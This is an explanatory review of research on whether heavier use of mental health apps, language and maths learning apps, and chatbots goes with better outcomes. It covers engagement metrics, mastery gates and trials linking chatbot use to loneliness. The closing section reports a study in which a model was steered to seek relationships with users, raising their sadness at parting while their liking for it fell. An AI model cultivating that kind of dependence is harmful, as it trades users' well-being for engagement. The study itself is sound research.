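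Recovery can reduce engagement, because people who feel well may stop using an app. *Engagement and attrition in digital mental health* (Smith, Ward and colleagues, 2025) reports the conclusions of an international expert group that included people with experience of mental illness. The group found no clear evidence that more engagement improves outcomes. It also pointed out that people leave for good reasons, such as having recovered, using what they learned without the app, or having met their own goals, which some researchers call "e-attainment".

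Suppose two people start using an app with a depression score of 16, and each will stop once their score reaches 4. Dana's score falls by 2 points per session, so she stops after six sessions. Eli's falls by half a point per session, so after twelve sessions he is at 10 and still using the app. Eli has had twice as many sessions as Dana and improved half as much, even though every session helped them both. In a group of people like these, more use would correlate with less improvement.

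Symptoms also affect use. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, a US survey, found that people with moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety had 1.71 times the odds of using AI for mental health support, after adjustment for other characteristics. But depression reduces motivation and concentration, so very ill people may find an app too much effort.

Hampole, McCaslin-Rodrigo and colleagues (2026), in *Posttraumatic Symptoms as Predictors of Engagement With a Mobile App*, studied the records of 27,517 users of Beyond MST, a free app for people who experienced sexual trauma in the military. Of the 3,689 who filled in its questionnaire on post-traumatic stress, those with moderate symptoms used the app on the most days, though only slightly more than those with very mild or very severe symptoms.

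Severity can bias the results in either direction, depending on what a study compares. If the most severely ill people use the app most, the app will look harmful in a study that compares how ill people are at one moment. It may look helpful in a study that compares how much people improve, because those who start out most ill have the most room to get better, with or without treatment.

These influences have opposing effects, so 0.16 could be too high or too low as an estimate of the effect of extra use. Linardon and colleagues note that people may use an app more because they are benefiting from it, and call for trials that randomly assign different amounts of use.

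### How much use is enough?

Dana needed six sessions. An app that kept her for another twenty would have raised its usage figures without making her any better. Digital health researchers call what she needed "effective engagement". *Developing and Evaluating Digital Interventions to Promote Behavior Change*, a set of recommendations from an international workshop, defines it as "sufficient engagement to achieve the intended outcomes". The term also appears in the title of a 2016 consensus paper by Yardley, Spring and colleagues, *Understanding and promoting effective engagement with digital behavior change interventions*.

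Effective engagement varies by person and purpose, and it is not the same as maximum engagement. According to the workshop's recommendations, one period of in-depth use may be enough for some users to learn a skill or start a habit, while others may need brief prompts for years, each arriving when the new behaviour is called for. A company therefore has to find out how much use the intended change requires for its own product and each kind of user.

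Sometimes people get better with very little use. Smith and colleagues cite a guided, single-session online treatment that reduced intrusive memories of trauma at work. They also cite an ultra-brief online treatment that reduced anxiety and depression about as much as one of standard length. They suggest that researchers could sometimes try to make long use unnecessary instead of trying to increase it. Under almost any points system, a user who got better in one session would have one of the lowest scores.

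Low use is not generally a good sign, because most people who leave a mental health app early probably do so without having recovered. Usage logs can't distinguish them from people who left after recovering. Telling the two groups apart requires asking people how they are doing, ideally after they have stopped opening the app.

### Chatbots: steady use or bursts?

The trials Linardon and colleagues reviewed contain very little about generative AI apps, in which users talk freely with a language model instead of working through fixed exercises. Newer studies fill part of the gap, but most of their authors work for the companies that make the apps or for firms those companies hire, and none of the studies randomly assigned people to use an app or go without.

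McAlister (2026), in *Patterns of Engagement With an AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health*, looked at when and how much people used Mental, a chatbot app marketed mainly to men. The app's maker is a client of McAlister's employer. The study linked the usage records of 112 people, each with at least five sessions, to a survey they answered in early 2026 for a $20 gift card.

McAlister described each person's use with two numbers. The first was a Gini coefficient, better known as a measure of income inequality. Here it was close to 0 if someone spread their use evenly across days and close to 1 if they packed it into a few. The second described the distribution of a person's session lengths and was meant to separate sustained sessions from fragmented ones. McAlister then divided people at the median on both numbers, which produced four groups:

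| Pattern of use | Users | Average number of sessions | Minutes per session | Depression (0–24) | Anxiety (0–21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended and clustered | 25 | 30 | 12 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Extended and evenly spread | 31 | 64 | 16 | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| Brief and clustered | 31 | 12 | 16 | 6.2 | 6.0 |
| Brief and evenly spread | 25 | 13 | 13 | 10.6 | 10.0 |

People with long sessions clustered together had the fewest symptoms, and people with short, evenly spread sessions had the most. The gap is large. Many of the app trials used a score of 10 on a similar scale as the entry cutoff for depression, so the average person in the bottom row would have qualified.

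A streak rewards the pattern of use in the bottom row and penalises bursts of use, however long the sessions. People in the bottom row averaged only 13 sessions, so few can have had a very long streak, but their pattern of use is similar enough to a streak to cast doubt on treating streaks as a sign of health.

The survey measured symptoms only once, so it cannot show whether daily check-ins made people ill or the symptoms came first. People who felt anxious every day may simply have opened the app every day, while people who had occasional bad patches used it in bursts. McAlister points out that in ordinary therapy the therapist sets the schedule for regular attendance, whereas chatbot users decide for themselves how often to use it, so regular use may be a sign of continuing need.

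The result also depends on excluding people with fewer than five sessions. When McAlister included those with two to four, the differences between the groups shrank to a fraction of their size and the regression results were no longer significant. McAlister attributes this to the two numbers being unreliable with fewer than five sessions, which is reasonable, but the finding still applies only to people who stayed that long.

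The label "extended" may also be misleading, because the "extended and clustered" group had the shortest average sessions in the table, calculated by dividing each group's total time by its number of sessions. The contrast between even and clustered use is easier to trust because it appears in both halves of the table.

A larger study of Ash seems to point the other way. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,284 new users for four weeks. Users rated their life satisfaction, relationships and sleep, and reported how many days in the past week they had left home. All four measures improved a little, with life satisfaction, for example, rising from 4.96 to 5.46 out of 10. People who used Ash on more days, in more sessions or for more minutes improved more, after adjustment for their starting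 scores.

The link between use and outcomes was about as weak as in the trials of older apps. Each measure of use accounted for about 1% of the remaining variation in an outcome, equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.1. Ten more active days in the month were associated with a life satisfaction score about a quarter of a point higher.

The number of messages a person sent did not significantly predict any of the four outcomes, which counts against a formula like the invented coach's that awards a point for every message. Message counts did predict how strongly users felt that they and Ash were working towards shared goals. The contrast with the other measures is less clear than these results suggest, though, because message counts narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance in predicting life satisfaction, and the study did not test whether they were a worse predictor than active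 days.

Both studies can be right, because McAlister compared how ill people were at one moment, while Van Swearingen and colleagues looked at change from a starting point. Distressed people may use a chatbot more regularly, and among people who start out equally distressed, the regular users may improve slightly more.

Van Swearingen and colleagues suggest that encouraging people to return regularly may help more than encouraging long conversations. That would support features like streaks, but their data do not establish that regular use causes more improvement. People chose how often to use the app, and the study measured use and improvement over the same four weeks, so people whose lives were improving may have found it easier to keep a routine. The study included only people who answered a questionnaire inside the app in week four, so most of those who left early, whether they got better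 or worse, are missing. Half of those included had used Ash on at least 19 of the 28 days. Two of the four authors work for Slingshot AI, and a third received a stipend from it.

*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier pilot of Ash that followed people for longer. It included 299 American adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety. The researchers grouped participants by how their symptoms changed: 57% did not respond, 37% improved and 6% improved rapidly. Within the two improving groups, people who used Ash more had larger drops in symptoms. This is weak evidence that use helps, because the researchers had defined those groups by improvement, which left out more than half the sample.

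On average, depression had fallen considerably by week ten and was still as low at the twelve-month follow-up. The median participant sent about 51 messages a week during the first six weeks and none in the second half of the year. This pattern is consistent with effective engagement, if Ash taught people something that lasted, but also with natural recovery, and without a control group nobody can tell which it was. Either way, a usage score would have fallen during months when participants, on average, kept their gains.

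Return rates can overstate how many people keep using an app. *Real-World Engagement With a Generative AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* (McAlister, Jewell and Huberty) examines 59,602 sessions by 5,082 paying subscribers to Mental and reports that users came back after 92.6% of sessions. Heavy users dominate that figure, since a person with 100 sessions contributes 99 returns, while 31% of subscribers never came back after their first session. People who rated a session highly were more likely to return, so return visits partly reflect satisfaction, but the study did not measure whether symptoms improved.

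### What people do in the app matters too

Counts of minutes and sessions don't measure what an app contains. *Identifying what works in mental health apps through meta-regression analyses* (Kraiss, Fiß and colleagues, 2026) examines which techniques are associated with improvement. It covers 169 randomised trials with 41,807 participants and records which of 34 techniques each group received, including the comparison groups. For each technique separately, it tests whether groups that received it improved more than groups that did not.

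The table shows some of the results with outliers removed. The estimates are in standardised units, and a more negative number means a larger drop in symptoms.

| Technique | Groups that received it (of 340) | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxation | 104 | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| Activity scheduling (planning worthwhile things to do) | 36 | −0.31 | −0.24 |
| Stimulus control (changing the cues that set off a behaviour) | 11 | −0.37 | −0.30 |
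| Exposure in real life (facing what one fears) | 18 | −0.19, not significant | −0.32 |
| Exposure in the imagination | 4 | −0.25, not significant | −0.74 |
| Desensitisation (getting used to a fear in small steps) | 5 | −0.47 | −0.57 |
| Personal strengths | 21 | −0.10, not significant | −0.09, not significant |
| Graded tasks (splitting a task into steps) | 10 | −0.10, not significant | −0.13, not significant |

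Techniques that involve facing a fear are especially helpful for anxiety, which fits what therapists have long found in person. Most apps would give an anxious user the same points for twenty minutes spent listing personal strengths as for twenty minutes of an exposure exercise, though the exposure exercise would probably help more.

Apps with more techniques also did better, by 0.03 units per technique. For anxiety, the advantage seemed to reverse beyond about 15 techniques, though only 14 groups had that many.

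Apps usually combine several techniques, so these estimates don't isolate the effect of each one. The estimate for relaxation, for example, may include the effect of the CBT exercises that come with it. The estimates for many common techniques are close to the average effect of mental health apps as a whole, as one would expect if each partly reflected the whole package. The largest estimates are based on four or five groups. Trial reports often leave out what an app contained, and only 36% of the trial authors contacted by Kraiss and colleagues answered a survey about it. Kraiss and colleagues also had no information on how much of each technique people received. They raise the possibility that engagement, helped by gamification and personalisation, explains more of the improvement than any particular technique.

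A few trials counted specific exercises as well as general use. In one trial of a social anxiety app that Linardon and colleagues reviewed, researchers tested ten measures of engagement. Hours in the app, sessions, clicks and characters typed did not significantly predict improvement, while lessons and exposure exercises did. In a trial of a depression app, sessions and time also did not predict improvement, but exercises in becoming more active and in rethinking negative thoughts did. With so many measures, some of these results could be due to chance, and in the first trial a separate count of "fear-provoking" exercises did not predict improvement. Still, an app that has to keep a score would do better to count evidence-backed exercises than days of use.

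## Do people who practise more on learning apps learn more?

Skill is easier to test than well-being, because a learner can sit a language or maths exam without the app. People who complete more lessons tend to improve slightly more on such tests, though the link depends heavily on what the app counts. The link has also become less reliable now that students can have chatbots do the practice for them.

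### Duolingo's search for a proxy

Duolingo constantly runs A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of the app. Language exams are too slow for judging each A/B test, so the company needs a proxy for learning that it can check every day. In an undated blog post, Duolingo describes the four proxies it has tried.

The company first counted total sessions. A session could be a lesson, a quick review or a timed game, and harder ones took longer. Someone with 15 minutes a day might finish five easy sessions or three hard ones, so the count favoured people who repeated short, easy material.

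Duolingo then added up the time people spent learning, but a small group of very studious users dominated the total. When it changed a competitive feature such as the leaderboards, most of the increase in learning time came from this group, who the company thought were already doing more than enough.

Duolingo's third measure was the share of learners who reached 15 minutes a day. The company chose that target after formal studies, talks with its curriculum experts and a look at how people already used the app. The measure kept a few heavy users from dominating the figure, but it also missed some progress, since a learner who went from 3 minutes a day to 14 did not change it. It also counted time on all activities equally, and Duolingo concluded that some activities teach more than others.

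The current measure, Time Spent Learning Well (TSLW), therefore gives more weight to the "path", the main sequence of lessons, stories and reviews in which learners meet new material:

TSLW = minutes on the path + 0.5 × minutes in other lessons

A learner who spends 15 minutes on the path scores 15. Another who spends 5 minutes on the path and 20 on other exercises also scores 15 (5 + 0.5 × 20). These equal scores reflect equal learning only if the other exercises teach half as much per minute as the path, and the post doesn't justify that weight. If they taught a quarter as much, the second learner should score 10, and if they taught three quarters as much, 20.

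Duolingo has used time spent learning well (TSLW) to judge many changes. Giving more points for path lessons added about 1.8 million minutes a day. Making lessons shorter lowered TSLW, while adding new content to the path always raised it. The company also keeps some features that don't raise TSLW, reasoning that people who quit learn nothing.

A/B tests are good evidence that a change altered what people did. But TSLW is a proxy for learning, and the post reports no language test results for any of these changes. A longer path gives keen learners more to do, so TSLW would probably rise even if the new lessons taught badly.

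### Which kinds of practice went with better test scores?

Duolingo supports TSLW by citing an "independent study" from Northern Arizona University and East Carolina University in which completed lessons were the best predictor of learning. The study appears to be *The effects of frequency, duration, and intensity on L2 learning through Duolingo* (Sudina and Plonsky, 2023), where "L2" means a second language. A Duolingo grant funded the paper.

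Sudina and Plonsky followed 287 American adults, with an average age of 44, who were learning Spanish or French. The participants took a written test, in which they completed words with missing letters, and an oral test, in which they repeated sentences aloud. They then used the app as they liked for six months and took both tests again. To stay in the study and receive a $100 gift card, they had to log in at least twice a week.

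Their scores rose only modestly. The average written score, for example, went from 28% to 32% in French and from 27% to 32% in Spanish. The table shows how strongly different measures of use correlated with these gains:

| What the app recorded | Correlation with oral gains (95% interval) | Correlation with written gains (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons completed | 0.21 (0.07 to 0.35) | 0.26 (0.13 to 0.40) |
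| Level reviews (the final lesson of a level) | 0.21 (0.07 to 0.34) | 0.11 (−0.04 to 0.27) |
| Logins | 0.14 (0.03 to 0.26) | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.17) |
| Days with at least one lesson | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.24) | 0.06 (−0.07 to 0.19) |
| Total minutes | 0.01 (−0.16 to 0.18) | 0.20 (0.05 to 0.35) |
| Stories completed | −0.02 (−0.16 to 0.14) | 0.07 (−0.04 to 0.18) |
| Practice of skills already completed | −0.06 (−0.19 to 0.07) | 0.08 (−0.04 to 0.22) |

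Learners who spent more minutes practising made larger written gains, but only because they also finished more lessons. When Sudina and Plonsky included both minutes and lessons completed in one statistical model, lessons still predicted written gains (standardised coefficient 0.20), while minutes added almost nothing (0.02). For oral gains, level reviews were the only significant predictor. Each model explained about 6% of the variation in learners' gains.

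Duolingo's summary is therefore accurate for the written test, but level reviews did at least as well as lessons on the oral test. The study supports the idea behind TSLW, since new lessons were associated with gains and repeating old skills was not. It gives less support to the formula, which counts minutes. A confused learner who needs ten minutes for a lesson adds twice as much to TSLW as one who finishes it in five. TSLW also counts stories on the path in full, although the number of stories completed had almost no correlation with gains. The courses had a different layout in 2021, so some activities may have changed since.

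The number of days with a lesson, the measure closest to a streak, correlated only weakly with oral and written gains. This may be because almost all participants practised about equally often, on an average of 155 days out of a possible 180, and a correlation is hard to detect when a measure varies so little. Using a standard correction for this, Sudina and Plonsky estimate that in a more varied group the correlation would be 0.46 for oral gains and 0.11 for written ones. The 0.46 is speculative because it extrapolates to occasional users, whom the study excluded.

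As with the mental health apps, people chose how much to do, so motivation may explain part of the link between lessons and gains. People who reported more motivation at the start completed more lessons (a correlation of 0.22) and made larger written gains (0.17). By a rough calculation from these figures, holding motivation constant would lower the correlation between lessons and written gains only from 0.26 to about 0.23. But the five-item questionnaire measured motivation crudely, and it didn't cover talent, free time or earlier study. About three quarters of the participants had studied the language before using Duolingo. Learning more could also lead people to complete more lessons, because those who pick up a language easily get through lessons faster.

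A few extreme users may also have influenced the results. The average participant completed 527 lessons, but one completed 19,701, or more than 100 a day.

### The 5 percent problem

Makers of school software often report much more impressive results, but these cover only some pupils. Laurence Holt examined such claims for mathematics programs in *The 5 Percent Problem* (Education Next, autumn 2024). All four gains below are for pupils who used the program as recommended.

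| Program | Year of the study | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Khan Academy | 2022 | 0.26 |
| i-Ready | 2019 | 0.22 |
| DreamBox | 2016 | 0.20 |
| IXL | 2023 | 0.14 |

A gain of 0.26 standard deviations is equivalent to several months of extra schooling. For Khan Academy, using the program "as recommended" meant at least 30 minutes a week, and only 4.7% of the pupils in the 99-district study did so. Holt reports similarly low shares for the other programs.

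If those 4.7% gained 0.26 standard deviations and everyone else gained nothing, the average gain across all pupils would be 0.047 × 0.26, or about 0.01 standard deviations. This estimate is pessimistic, since lighter users may have learned something. Still, a school that buys the program for all its pupils should expect an average gain much closer to 0.01 than to 0.26.

Even the 0.26 may not be due to the program. The 4.7% may be keener on mathematics, or have parents who make sure they do their homework, and Holt suggests that they might have gained as much from practice on paper. In the DreamBox study, teachers and schools accounted for more of the variation in use than pupils' preferences did. That makes pupils' motivation a less likely explanation, but teachers who organise regular practice may also teach better in other ways.

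The software may also suit stronger pupils better. One researcher watched a pupil click every answer because she didn't understand the instruction to "isolate the variable". In another class, the program counted watching an explanatory video as a hint and deducted points. Few pupils watched one, and the penalty discouraged those who most needed the explanation.

Ken Koedinger, an expert on education technology at Carnegie Mellon University, told Holt there is solid evidence that the amount of practice directly affects learning. But the vendors' figures don't show how much the other 95% of pupils would gain if a school got them to practise as well.

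### Can AI improve practice without improving the learner?

When pupils practise with generative AI, solving more problems correctly is weaker evidence that they have learned more, though schools and apps usually assume that they have. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, which reports a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a large high school in Turkey. The pupils came from about fifty classes in grades nine to eleven and had four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

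Some pupils practised with GPT Base, a tutor that worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which was instructed to give hints designed by teachers instead of solutions. A third group practised without AI. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

| Group | Practice grades, compared with no AI | Exam grades, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
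| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | Most of the harm avoided |

In the exam, the pupils without AI did better than the GPT Base group, although a company that looked only at practice grades would have concluded that both tutors were a great success and that the pupils without AI were falling behind. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils had used GPT Base as a "crutch". GPT Tutor was clearly the better design, but it only avoided harm, which is a much smaller achievement than its 127% gain in practice grades would lead a reader to expect.

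Trials from 2026 show that AI help doesn't have to reduce learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen group was allowed to use AI. On a test without AI straight afterwards, that group scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later the difference was 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations). Across 14 other experiments they reviewed, the average effect was 0.19 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29).

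The essay results show that the quality of someone's work can be a misleading measure of how much they learned. Students who had AI write for them got essay ratings 1.50 standard deviations above those of the group without AI. When everyone wrote another essay without AI a week later, the advantage had gone (−0.14). Students who mainly asked AI to explain things wrote only slightly better essays at first (0.09), but did better on the tests. An engagement score based on the finished essay would have ranked these two groups in the wrong order.

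Only 9% of the trial's AI users, fewer than ten people, purely delegated the work. Users also chose how to use the AI, and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) warns that stronger or more motivated learners may be the ones who ask for explanations. Better evidence comes from experiments that randomly steer people towards one way of using the same AI, for example by giving the AI a tutoring prompt that withholds answers. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments. In four, steering learners towards doing the thinking themselves raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. The other two found no clear gain.

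Students can also get higher marks on assignments with no detectable change in learning. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning* (2026), researchers randomly gave 75 of 153 students on a mathematical proof course earlier access to AI support. Those students handed in better homework. On the next exam, which everyone took without AI, they averaged 69.95 and the others averaged 71.52, a difference that was not statistically significant. The trial was too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction.

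AI can also teach well when it is used only for teaching. *StudentBench* (2026) compares AI and human tutors in preparing people for the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools, and finds equivalent learning gains. Both kinds of tutor planned their lessons around the student's mistakes on a first test but had no access to the questions on the second, so they could not give students the answers.

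How AI use relates to learning therefore depends on whether students do the thinking themselves. A count of messages or finished tasks doesn't show whether a student asked for an explanation or just the answer.

### Effort gates and mastery gates

The gates described so far mostly reward effort, whereas a mastery gate opens once a learner has shown that they can do something. In May 2026, Duolingo's *Shareholder letter Q1 2026* (2026) announced a mastery gate in the form of a session at the end of each unit that users must pass to continue. The session also helps the company see how well each unit teaches. Duolingo states in the letter that the gate is better for learning, but gives no test results.

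A mastery gate has an advantage in principle, because its score depends on what the learner can do. Withholding the next feature can also be justified, since someone who hasn't understood the present tense may get little from a unit on the past tense. But an app has to infer mastery from the learner's answers.

Bayesian knowledge tracing, which tutoring programs have used since the 1990s, is a common method of estimating what a learner knows. For each skill, the program keeps an estimate, *K*, of the probability that the learner knows it. The method also uses three other probabilities. The slip rate, *s*, is the chance that someone who knows the skill gets a question wrong. The guess rate, *g*, is the chance that someone who doesn't know it gets the question right. The learning rate, *t*, is the chance that someone who doesn't know the skill learns it while working on a question.

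After a correct answer, the program first updates its estimate with Bayes' rule and then allows for learning:

K′ = K(1 − s) / [K(1 − s) + (1 − K)g]

new K = K′ + (1 − K′)t

Suppose K starts at 0.4, the slip rate is 0.1, the guess rate is 0.2 and the learning rate is 0.1. After one correct answer, K′ is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75, and learning raises the new estimate to 0.775. A second correct answer raises the estimate to 0.945, and a third to 0.989. If the gate is set at 0.95, the learner falls just short after two correct answers and passes after three.

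A wrong third answer lowers the estimate from 0.945 to about 0.72, whereas points for effort normally only go up.

The inference depends on the guess rate. A learner who can't do a question might guess right one time in five, but a chatbot will nearly always get it right. Suppose a student asks AI for the answer to half the questions they can't do. Their real chance of a correct answer without the skill is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. If they copy every answer from an AI that is always right, correct answers carry no information about what they know. The table shows what the program would estimate if it knew how the student was working:

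| Correct answers in a row | Student works alone | AI for half the questions they can't do | AI for every question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.775 | 0.550 | 0.460 |
| 2 | 0.945 | 0.682 | 0.514 |
| 3 | 0.989 | 0.787 | 0.563 |

The program receives only the students' answers, so it gives all three a score of 0.989 and passes them. The student who used AI for half the difficult questions would need seven correct answers in a row to justify passing. The right-hand column is still generous, because it is based on the assumption that copying an answer teaches as much as working it out.

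This seems to be happening on a large scale. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) analysed ten years of records from ALEKS, a mathematics platform with more than four million students a year. ALEKS infers mastery by a different method, but that method also assumes that students produce their own answers. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require manipulating a graph on screen.

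In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 27% in college courses, 31% in high school and 9% in middle school. It did not detectably change among ten-year-olds. Separate placement tests showed the same pattern when students were unsupervised, but not when they were supervised. If students had become quicker at word problems, they should have been quicker under supervision too.

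Some placement tests include randomly chosen questions on earlier material. Under supervision, students' odds of answering word problems correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems (95% confidence interval 2% to 44%). Without supervision, the odds rose by 85%. If 60% of students used to answer a question correctly, these changes would bring that to about 53% with supervision and 74% without.

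Rismanchian and colleagues did not observe anyone using AI. Their records of study time and their placement tests came from different groups of students, so they can't show that the students who hurried through their practice were the ones who later failed. Four of the five researchers work for the company that owns ALEKS, although the finding does not favour its product. AI use is still the most plausible explanation for the opposite results with and without supervision.

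Contractor and Reyes's more encouraging result does not contradict this. In their trial, both groups spent about the same time on the task, and most students used the full 35 minutes. On ALEKS, by contrast, students with a chatbot can finish early, and they have an incentive to do so because they pass the mastery gate sooner.

People who study a language for pleasure have less reason to cheat than students who need a grade. But even an honest learner can pass a mastery gate and later lose the skill. Standard knowledge tracing doesn't account for forgetting, so if it estimated a 0.989 probability of mastery at the end of a unit, the estimate would be the same after six months without practice.

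## Are people who talk more with chatbots better off?

People who choose to talk more with chatbots tend to be worse off than people who talk less. This alone doesn't show that chatbots harm them, since lonely people have more reason to look for company. But in 2026, two randomised experiments changed how much people used AI, and both suggest that more use makes people lonelier.

Most of the evidence concerns general chatbots such as ChatGPT and companion apps. The usual outcome is loneliness, which researchers measure with questionnaires.

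### Assigned conditions and chosen use

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, ran the best-known trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They followed 981 people for four weeks and collected more than 300,000 messages, or about 11 per person per day. They randomly assigned each person a way of talking to the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and a type of conversation (open-ended, personal or non-personal). They then measured loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use.

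The assigned conditions had no significant effect on these outcomes, but people who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse, whichever condition they were in. People who trusted the chatbot more, or felt more socially attracted to it, tended to be more dependent on it.

The trial randomly assigned people to conditions, but not how much they talked with the chatbot. With three groups of 327 people each and no adjustment for starting scores, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between conditions of about 0.2 standard deviations, and could easily miss a smaller one. Everyone had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether people would have been better off without it.

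As with the mental health apps, feeling worse may lead to heavy use as well as result from it. Two of the four outcomes would also correlate with heavy use almost by definition, because someone who depends on a chatbot is likely to use it a lot.

Following people for longer helps to establish whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed 2,149 adults in four English-speaking countries up to four times over a year. According to PsyPost, the results suggest a loop in which loneliness leads people to use chatbots for company, and that use deepens their loneliness.

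Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. After accounting for initial well-being and later use, they found that heavy use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being in the second survey. But heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and those who did had lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with other people in person.

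The estimated effect is small. People whose use was one standard deviation more intensive spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, and each additional standard deviation of time with others was associated with 0.14 standard deviations higher well-being. Multiplying the two gives a well-being loss of about 0.02 standard deviations through less time with others. The chatbot may not have caused even that loss, because the later use, the time with others and the later well-being all come from the same follow-up survey. Someone who became depressed during the year might have withdrawn from friends first and turned to the chatbot afterwards.

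### What happens when researchers change the amount of use?

In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) randomly chose some of the French adults in their study and asked them to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The others carried on as usual. The group asked to talk to AI became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood, and ate more dinners alone.

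Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* that the users also enjoyed the conversations. A company that tracked use and user ratings would have seen a popular feature with rising engagement while its users were getting lonelier.

With 12,365 participants, the trial could detect very small effects. Splitting that sample into two equal groups and comparing them gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, so a statistically significant effect could still be small. The participants also talked to AI as a daily assignment from researchers, and they may have gotten less out of it than someone who turns to a chatbot on a bad night.

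In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took AI away instead. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to stop for $40 a week. A browser extension blocked more than thirty AI services for two weeks in one group and one day in the other.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. If loneliness follows a bell curve, that would move a person of average loneliness to about the 46th percentile. The two-week group also met more people in person and felt more supported, but their mood and broader well-being did not change significantly. Two weeks after the block ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

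Few of these people used ChatGPT as a friend, and 84% used it most often for productivity. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI takes over small requests that would otherwise start a conversation, such as asking a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas. Some participants described this, but only about 8% of the written answers mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, and 42% reported little or no change in their social lives.

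The study has weaknesses. In the two-week group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% in the one-day group, and the people who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed. Participants knew they had given up AI, and some may have made a special effort to see friends. The loneliness result (p = 0.03) would not be very convincing alone, but it is more credible alongside the French trial, in which the opposite change in use had the opposite effect.

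### The same number of messages, but less loneliness with a human

Whether a chatbot helps also depends on what it replaces. In a trial that Ruo-Ning Li led at the University of British Columbia, 296 first-semester students spent two weeks doing one daily task, either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend", or writing a one-sentence journal entry. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted another person became less lonely, and that the chatbot worked no better than the journal.

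The researchers designed the chatbot, Sam, to be good company. It listened actively, validated students' feelings and expressed care. Yet loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a person and by about 2% in each of the other two groups, including the one that talked to Sam, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

Students in both chat groups exchanged an average of eight to ten messages a day, according to PsyPost. That comes to 112 to 140 messages over two weeks. If each message earned one point, as in the invented AI coach, the average student in either group would have passed the 100-point gate. The score would have shown no difference between a conversation partner who eased loneliness and one who eased it little more than a journal did.

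The human partners had some advantages, though. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, notes that the paired students had briefly met in person beforehand, and that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. A fellow student might also become a friend on campus and introduce their partner to other people. With about 100 students in each group, the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit from the chatbot.

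### Wanting a chatbot more while liking it less

A chatbot can also become harder to leave without becoming more enjoyable. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly varied how much the model behaved like someone seeking a relationship.

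They did this by changing the model's activations, the numbers inside it that represent the text it is processing. They trained a "steering vector", *v*, that corresponds to behaviour such as joking, simulating emotion and showing interest in the user. They then added a multiple of it while the model was running:

new activations = old activations + λv

The model had five versions, each with a different value of λ. It behaved normally at λ = 0, was cold and formal at λ = −1, and was most relationship-seeking at λ = +1. The table compares the versions with λ above zero to those with λ below zero, on scales from 0 to 100.

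| What participants reported | Relationship-seeking versions compared with relationship-avoiding ones | Over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | 7.4 points higher | The advantage shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | No significant difference | Little change in the comparison |
| Mood after a conversation | 2.5 points higher | The lift in mood faded |
| Feeling understood and connected | 10.3 points higher | Fell, and fell faster with relationship-seeking versions |
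| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points higher | Rose, and rose faster with relationship-seeking versions |

Psychologists distinguish between liking something and wanting it. The two usually go together, but in some addictions people want something more and more while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of their participants as showing early signs of this pattern, because their sadness at parting from the model rose while their liking for it fell. Relationship-seeking models produced about one extra case for every 23 people. When people also used these models for emotional conversations, there was about one extra case for every 11 people.

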